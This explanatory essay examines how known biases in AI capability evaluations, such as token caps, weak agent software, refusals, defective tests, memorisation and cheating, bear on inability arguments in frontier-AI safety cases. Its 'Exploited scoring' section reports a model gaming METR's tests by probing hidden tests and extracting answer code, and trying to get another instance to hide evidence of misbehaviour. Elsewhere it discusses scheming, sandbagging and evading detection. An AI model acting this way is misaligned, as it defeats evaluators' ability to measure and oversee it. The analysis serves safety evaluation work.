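# Handling known biases in capability evaluations within AI safety cases

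## What a capability reading has to prove in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation, railways and offshore engineering now use it too. Developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to write safety cases as well. Much of the evidence in them comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or finishing a day's worth of engineering without help. Evaluators know that some of these tests are biased, meaning that under certain conditions they systematically understate or overstate what the model can do. Anyone who writes or reviews a safety case then has to work out which claims a biased result can still support.

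Suppose a developer claims that a new model cannot carry out cyberattacks that would take a skilled human 40 hours. The developer tests the model on hacking exercises of varying length. The model can handle exercises of up to about 2 hours but mostly fails at much longer ones. The 2-hour result is far below 40 hours, but the people who built the exercises know that the test gives results that are too low for strong models.

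That last detail has a real counterpart in *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It puts the strongest models' time horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours when each attempt may use 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes and produces), and at roughly 14 hours when it may use 50 million. AISI concedes that its cap on tokens, together with its simple agent software, "artificially lowers success rates". It keeps the cap because without it the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated, and because a common cap lets it compare models. If the developer's 2-hour result is too low by a factor of seven, the true figure is 14 hours and the claim still holds. The claim is false if the result is too low by a factor of more than 20, and the developer can't tell from the result alone which is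 the case.

### From a reading to a decision

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the condition that counts as safe enough; the paper's example is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope sets who may use the system, with which safeguards, and for how long the case holds. The other two parts are the evidence and the argument that connects it to the objective. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make decisions such as whether to release the model. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument, such as a failure to address a known bias in the tests, counts against the developer.

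The simplest safety argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument and define it as the claim that a system is not capable of X "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from a control argument, in which existing safeguards would stop the system, and a trustworthiness argument, in which the system could do X but consistently behaves well. Their template for cyber risk shows how to test an inability argument. It starts with a specific danger, such as a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, attacks critical infrastructure as effectively as a trained apprentice would. It then replaces that danger with exercises that evaluators can run and score, and sets a threshold at which the safety claim fails or the developer must add stronger safeguards.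 If the non-expert with the model still scores below the apprentice, the claim holds.

The threshold needs its own justification because it determines which decision follows from a score. Goemans and colleagues ask for data on how people at each skill level perform on the same exercises, which is needed to tell which score corresponds to apprentice-level skill. They also require a separate claim that the evaluators got the model's best performance, and a known bias toward low scores directly challenges that claim.

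METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, offers a worked example with a number at each step. It asked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model of late 2025, or further models along the same trend over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or sustain themselves outside human control. Its measure was the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gave the model about 170 tasks whose human completion times it knew, mostly from paid contractors, and fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

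p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For this model it came to 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend forward on aggressive assumptions and arrived at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It took 20 hours as a rough upper bound on such projections, judged that even this level fell short of what the two dangers require, and concluded that the risk was low.

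### The instrument, and what it is supposed to measure

A horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes is a fact about a model and a test set-up jointly. It helps to call the whole set-up the instrument (the tasks, the agent software around the model, the computing budget, the scoring rule and the statistical model) and to call the number it gives for a model the reading. METR's own checks show how far the reading moves when one part of the instrument changes and the model stays the same:

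- Without seven tasks that METR judged to be faulty, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- With runs in which the model cheated counted as successes, it was 3 hours 50 minutes.
- In OpenAI's own Codex agent software, and on a slightly different set of tasks, it fell below an hour.
- At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, it was about 30 minutes.

The same model can score very differently depending on the agent software around it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory errors. When another team put new agent software around the model, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

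Calling any of these readings too low means comparing it with the model's "true capability", which is hard to define. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish misuse, where only the abilities that human attackers could draw out of the model matter, from a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, where abilities that no human has managed to draw out may matter as well. True capability is therefore the best performance the model could reach under the conditions that the safety claim covers, and it can differ between two claims about the same model.

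Published safety cases do not always settle those conditions. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great stealth and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on an outside review, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its agent software, long-term memory and tools. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the relevant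 abilities in deployment.

The gap between those two claims is partly a matter of bias and partly one of relevance. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives a biological example of the relevance problem. A model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help somebody rescue a failed experiment. Even an unbiased test of a skill can leave open how that skill relates to the danger.

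### Bias and random error

Once the conditions are fixed, a reading breaks down into three terms:

reading = true capability + bias(capability, conditions) + random error

The division comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM, a joint committee of standards bodies, defines systematic error in its international vocabulary as the component that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, with an average generally assumed to be zero. JCGM reserves the word "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but in the relation above it means the error itself, which is negative when the instrument reads low.

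For time horizons, the relation works best in logarithms because the errors are multiplicative. If a test measures a 2-hour horizon for a model whose true horizon is 14 hours, its bias is log(2/14), or −log 7.

The bias depends on how strong the model is and on the test conditions. A regime is a range of conditions within which the bias behaves in one way. On a health benchmark, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget, so a cap at that level does not lower the scores. On long cyber tasks, however, the cap removes most of a strong model's measured horizon.

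Averaging n independent runs of a test shrinks the spread of the random error from σ to σ/√n but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's true horizon is 14 hours, but its readings scatter around 2 hours, with σ equal to 0.5 in natural logarithms. One run gives a 95% interval from about 45 minutes to 5.3 hours, and a hundred runs give an interval from about 1.8 to 2.2 hours. Neither interval contains 14 hours, though the narrower one looks more trustworthy.

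Even the random part may shrink more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty* (2015) warns chemists that the rule does not hold in every situation, and AI testing is one of the exceptions. Much of METR's uncertainty comes from the particular tasks in its suite, so repeated runs on those tasks do not reduce that part. AISI's estimates of longer horizons rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. New tasks would reduce this uncertainty, but the bias from the token cap would remain if they ran under the same cap.

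True capability equals the reading minus the bias and the random error. An inability argument, which claims that capability lies below a threshold, therefore needs both a low reading and a limit on how far the evaluation could understate capability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can supply that limit. They argue that evaluations can set only lower bounds on capability. In their view, a success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure proves little because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited the model's best performance.

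This seems right about readings taken alone, but it is less decisive against an argument that adds separate evidence about the bias. The quality of the upper bound then depends on the quality of that evidence. METR attempted such an argument. It read failed runs to see whether the failures were genuine, tried other agent software, and obtained OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. But METR did not verify that assurance, and it says it has only weak evidence that the model was not misleading its evaluators.

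### Which direction is dangerous

So far the concern has been readings that are too low, because the claim was that the model lacks a capability. Safety cases also contain other claims, and which error is dangerous depends on the claim.

| Claim | Example | Dangerous error | Effect of a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | A reading of 2 hours against a limit of 40 | The reading is too low | Remains in full |
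| The model is good enough to serve as a safeguard | An AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff | The reading is too high | Remains in full |
| The model is no more capable than its predecessor | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beside GPT-5 | The test reads lower, relative to the truth, for the new model than for the old | Cancels |
| Progress is no faster than before | Doubling times of cyber horizons | The test reads lower and lower as models improve | Cancels |

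The AI assistant example comes from a safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, in which the assistant monitors users' activity for breaches of the developer's rules. If a test overstates how many breaches the assistant catches, the developer relies on a monitor that misses attacks. If the test understates it, the developer wastes some money on a better monitor. A low bias therefore errs on the safe side here. In an inability argument, however, a test that understates capability can safely be used only to show that a model has reached the threshold, since the model's true capability is, random error aside, at least as high as its score.

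Some authors would rest the safety case on something other than inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) places DeepMind's inability argument within a larger case that relies mainly on control mechanisms. It finds that many doubts about the tests that would defeat an inability argument on its own matter less there. This makes the case more robust, but measurement is still needed to show that the control mechanisms work, and the concern then is results that overstate how well they do.

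Claims that compare two models are more forgiving, for a reason that shows up as soon as one reading is subtracted from the other:

difference in readings = difference in capability + difference in bias + random error

If a bias changes two models' scores by the same proportion, it doesn't affect the ratio between them. For example, removing METR's seven faulty tasks raised the time horizons of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its predecessor, GPT-5, by about 28%. Both original estimates were too low, but the ratio between them, about 1.2, was correct.

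The effect of the token cap does not cancel in this way. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and that the gap widens as the budget grows. With a larger budget, one recent model's measured horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. If an older model has a true horizon of 4 hours but is measured at 1 hour, and its successor has a true horizon of 14 hours but is measured at 2 hours, the test shows a doubling when the true horizon has grown three and a half times.

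Token limits can also make measured progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would turn a doubling time of eight months into one of five. The claim that progress is no faster than before compares two rates, so a bias that grew at the same steady pace through both periods would slow both measured rates equally and cancel out. A bias that starts or speeds up partway would not cancel, and could make an acceleration in capability look like a steady trend. A fixed token cap can easily produce such a bias, because it hardly affects models that solve only short tasks but limits later models that can solve long ones.

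## Where evaluations read low

Evaluations can underestimate a model's capabilities because of token caps, poor agent software, refusals or faulty scoring. Of these causes, token caps are the best measured. None of these requires the model to recognise the test and deliberately underperform. All four leave traces in the evaluation's records, which a developer can check before relying on the result.

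### Token budgets

An AI agent works on a task in steps. At each step, it writes a command, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. Every step uses tokens, and when the token budget runs out, the attempt ends and counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's public summary of the problem, measures how much larger budgets change the results. The team tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added AISI's earlier results on two sets of cyber tasks. Each model made ten attempts at every task in the five benchmarks, using the same simple agent software. An attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half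 of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether the answer was correct. In the other half, it learned only that the system had saved the answer.

The average gains below start from the largest budget that is typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
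| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Cyber tasks are among those with large gains from bigger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, models needed a budget increase from 10 to 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks.

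The table shows only small gains in software engineering, but it starts from about 16 million tokens, the top of the range used in published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro. The bottom of that range is about half a million. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. The same benchmark can therefore have a large bias in one laboratory and almost none in another, depending on how many tokens each allows. AISI explains the negligible gain on HealthBench by saying that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack.

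The two largest gains in the table are also the least certain. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and the gain varied between models by about as much as its average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not. In both cases, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. This is a fair way to score hacking, since an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. It is less fair for questions whose answers the user cannot check, where the 15.5-point gain would overstate how much the usual test understates capability.

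A token cap does the most damage on long tasks. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each with the time a skilled human would take. The relation is a power law, which one can write as

tokens = c · t^α

where t is the human time, c is a constant and AISI puts the exponent α at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With a budget of B tokens, an agent can then afford only tasks up to a length of about (B/c)^(1/α). Below that length the cap hardly matters, and above it the model fails however able it is. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

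The exponent is not yet reliable enough to calculate a correction. In AISI's illustration of the law, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60, so an exponent of at most 1 allows at most 60 times as many tokens, but the illustration implies closer to a thousand times as many. The examples would fit better if AISI had fitted time as a power of tokens instead of tokens as a power of time. AISI describes the detailed work as forthcoming. Until it is published, the law can be used to tell which tasks a cap will cut off first, but not how many hours to add to a reading.

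AISI found that the time horizon of the strongest models rose from about 2 to about 14 hours, measured only on cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at a 50% success rate. Its time horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

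The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the cyber suite takes a human 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14 hours comes from extending a fitted curve past the last data point. Even so, the 2.5-million-token cap clearly makes the evaluation read low. GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

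#### Newer models and the measured rate of progress

Until late 2025, a tight token budget did little to lower scores. Models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly produced more failed work. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task to find the source of the improvement. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, solved them more reliably on five, and needed fewer tokens per solution on only four.

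MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that scores level off at some budget in every period of model releases, and that this budget rises over time. MIRI finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, whereas AISI finds that newer models gain more from the same increase in budget. Both findings imply that a fixed cap hides more of a newer model's capability than of an older one's.

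Published figures for the rate of progress under a token cap differ, so they need to be used with care. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months (about 143 days) since late 2024, measured at 2.5 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* repeats that figure but also gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the capped budget, compared with 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens.

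The two capped figures probably describe different sets of models. The 4.7-month estimate reaches back to late 2024 and predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which far exceeded that trend. AISI's comparison of budgets covers only the past year's models and shows a 60% difference in trend. That difference is the safer number to use because both trends cover the same period. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 would mix the two sets of models, and the result would not be a measured doubling time.

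To check whether a budget was too small, an evaluator can first look at how the failed attempts ended. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens. On the other four benchmarks, at most 8% did, and the rest stopped because the model kept repeating the same answer. Many failures at the token limit, or a score still rising at that point, suggest that a larger budget would raise the score.

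Outside reviewers often lack even the basic facts for this check. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 did not state a token limit. Cost explains only some of the tight budgets. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and at most $60, but repeating such runs over many tasks is expensive.

### Weak elicitation

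Elicitation is what evaluators do to get a model's best performance, using prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. A large token budget helps little if the agent lacks a necessary tool or stops after its first error.

METR and Anthropic reported very different scores for the same model on the same subset of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. METR reported 0.51 for the model commonly called Claude Sonnet 3.6, and Anthropic later reported 0.21. Anthropic also reported 0.24 for the model's successor, Sonnet 3.7, so the gap between the two evaluators was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in method may account for part of the gap. Even so, a reader who saw only Anthropic's results would have thought both models much weaker at this work than METR had already shown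 the older one to be.

A more recent case is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In late 2025, the team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 using the team's own agent software. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the team that the same model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers. The team spent three days checking his results, corrected some grading errors, and then declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists the model at 78% on the hard version.

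A developer's own agent software does not always produce higher scores. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage over METR's default software for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or for GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code therefore greatly improved Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench but not its measured time horizon. The bias seems to depend on how well the software suits the tasks, and a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that the same software will bring out a model's best performance on another.

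Evaluators sometimes leave out a tool on purpose. OpenAI tested its web-research agent, Deep Research, on professional-level hacking exercises without internet access, and the agent still solved 70% of them. Removing internet access can be sensible if the solutions are online. But an attacker would have internet access, so the score is a lower bound on how much the agent could help an attacker.

#### Single attempts

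Allowing only one attempt per task also lowers the measured score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The right figure for a safety case depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily try ten times, and can recognise a success, needs only one attempt to work. If a first failure would alert the defenders, the single-attempt figure is the better estimate.

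To separate the effect of more attempts from that of more tokens, McFadyen and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, because the short attempts ended before the model had got far enough.

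The advantage of ten short attempts shrank for newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did better with a single long attempt. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six models. If it holds, the bias from single attempts is shrinking while the bias from token caps grows, and an evaluator's correction based on older models would be wrong for both.

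#### Refusals counted as failures

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and these evaluations consist of such requests. If a model refuses a hacking task and the scoring program finds no solution, it records a failure, so the result doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. An inability argument has to hold even without safeguards, so it can't rely on refusals, which are a safeguard that users may get around by rephrasing a request or, if they have the model's weights, by retraining it.

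If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the other 70, its reported score is 35%. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 50%, but that figure is right only if the refused tasks were no harder or easier than the rest. The results show only that the model would have solved between 35 and 65 of the tasks if it had refused none. This range widens as a developer makes the model more cautious, even if its abilities stay the same. A new model can therefore score lower than its predecessor on a dangerous skill just because it refuses more often.

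Transcripts reveal refusals that don't show up in total scores. AISI's case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals as well as faults in how agents used their tools. Transcripts also show when agents give up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. They can't reliably show why a model gave up, since a model that underperforms on purpose may leave the same kind of transcript.

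### Faulty tests

Even when a model does its best and finds the right answer, the scoring can mark it wrong. The most thorough public example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 and developers widely used to report progress. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its safety framework. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests.

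Three experts had checked every problem before it entered the set. The faults that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes survived that check. OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them:

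- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow. They demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct fixes. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault, although the original fix, and therefore the tests, dealt with three.
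- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other defects.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 except by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so progress may have seemed to slow partly because scores were nearing that limit.

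Defects of this kind lower the scores of strong models most, because those models lose points for correct work, while weak models would have failed most of the 82 problems anyway. So adding 16 points to every model's score would overcorrect the weak ones. The problems worth checking are those that strong models fail in nearly every run, especially where the error message refers to something missing from the task description.

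The same benchmark also produces scores that are too high, because its problems and solutions are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

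OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized, using up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This establishes that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but not how much that raised their scores. If GPT-5.2 produced all 31 suspicious solutions from memory, they would account for about 6 points of its score.

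These two errors do not simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the exact function name or parameter that a narrow test requires, so memorization helps most on the defective problems. How much it helps depends on what each developer included in its training data. Two models that both score 80% could therefore differ in real ability, if one lost points to bad tests and the other regained them through memorization.

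A developer can separate the errors only by measuring each one, for example by having engineers regrade rejected solutions and by testing the model on problems that have never been public. OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro. When it questioned models on that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions and no complete copy of an original fix.

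## Where evaluations read high, or cannot tell strong models apart

Besides memorised solutions, evaluation scores can be inflated by models exploiting the scoring program or by test tasks that are tidier than real work. In an inability argument, this error is on the safe side until someone corrects for it. If the correction is too large, the score will be too low, and the developer will no longer expect it to be an underestimate.

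### Exploited scoring

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's suite of software tasks. It caught the model cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

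The horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by a factor of about 24, compared with only 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

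A made-up example shows how much the success rate can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose that in ten runs at a long task, the model succeeds twice without cheating, fails twice without cheating, and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats in all ten runs, its success rate is 0% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success, while dropping the runs leaves no data.

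Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because a model that finds a shortcut early may never attempt the full task, even though it might have succeeded. But 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed lower bound, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

Counting cheating as success may overstate a model's capability, because the model gets credit for days of engineering when it only found the answer. For a claim about hacking, however, the exploit may itself be evidence of the dangerous skill. An evaluator would then have to judge how hard the exploit was to find, which has little to do with how long the intended task takes.

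Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Tasks near the 50% horizon are the most useful for estimating it. Without them, METR has to extrapolate the curve from shorter tasks that the model mostly solves, so a small change in those results changes the estimate a lot. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. As with refusals, the remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping the runs where it cheated makes it look too strong.

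With a limit of 40 hours, the whole safety case would depend on this scoring choice. The first estimate is below the limit, though its interval reaches it, and the other two are above. METR considers none of the three robust. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its contemporaries. This inference is reasonable but assumes that the model did not exploit the other benchmarks as well. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of them.

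A better remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, which replaces spoiled runs with usable ones. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules may help. But a fall in detected cheating would not prove that the problem had gone. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

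### Test tasks and real work

A score can overstate how well a model does real work even when the model follows all the rules. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that this makes them much cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people, earlier conversations and familiarity with a particular code base. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when they are scored on the quality of the whole result and not just on what a program can check.

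Automatic checking can miss flaws in an agent's work, so scores that rely on it can read high. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would have written an acceptable fix for only about 40% of the problems. This discount matters to a developer who wants to rely on the agent's code, but may not matter to an attacker who only needs an exploit to work.

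Training may widen the gap. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many of METR's longer tasks are hacking exercises and machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has openly targeted these skills in its Codex models. A developer that targets them for commercial reasons would raise its models' time horizons without an equal gain in other work.

Some developers now publish how often agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September post of the same name, gives October success rates of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

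METR's curve gives higher success rates for tasks of that length than OpenAI's two October figures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.8. With that slope and a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, the lowest of GPT-5.6 Sol's three readings, the curve gives a success rate of about 75% at three hours and just over 60% at six. A curve through OpenAI's figures, placed at three and six hours, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes, about a fifth as long. This comparison is loose, because the slope comes from an older model and OpenAI's figures cover whatever agents its researchers were using.

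The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the true gap is much larger. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers leaving out messy tasks because they need ones that a program can mark right or wrong. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

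Naam's 16 minutes looks plausible, since the curve through OpenAI's two figures reaches 80% at about 17 minutes. The benchmark side of his comparison is weaker because it is an estimate, not a METR measurement. It relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and on a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the horizon. His ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 9 hours at 80% success. The curve for GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest reading gives about 2 hours, which would make the ratio about 7. His comparison may involve stronger models, and the lowest reading may well be too low, but much of the difference between 7 and 33 comes from extrapolating the benchmarks.

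#### What the gap means

Naam takes the gap as evidence that models are far less capable than the horizon charts suggest. Part of it may instead come from how METR and OpenAI count hours. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and it thinks this probably overstates how long an expert would need. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field well can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own experienced researchers, a task that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors up to 30. That alone could explain a factor of five or seven but, as Naam points out, not a factor of 33.

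OpenAI's figures also have problems. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Such changes could also lower the figures, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data needed at least one human intervention. Part of the gap does seem to reflect real weakness, because models were weaker at judgment than at coding on METR's November 2026 suite, which adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*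 (2026).

Agents that fail at most long tasks can still speed up research if people check their work and try again. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but warned that an index built from easily checked tasks might exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot examine the case for themselves.

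How much the gap matters therefore depends on the danger being assessed. If a safety case claims that a model cannot do a research team's work alone, OpenAI's success rates are more direct evidence than a horizon on tidy tasks. They are weak evidence that the model cannot speed up the team, because the speed-up can come from work that people supervise.

A discount based on research work could be badly wrong for hacking. Attackers can often see whether an attack has worked, so hacking resembles a test task more than most research does. Dividing a measured horizon of 40 hours by Naam's factor of 33 would give a little over an hour, making a model that had reached the limit look harmless. Whoever makes the claim also has to state whose hours they mean, because an attack that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take only four for an expert who knows the target.

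### Too few hard tasks

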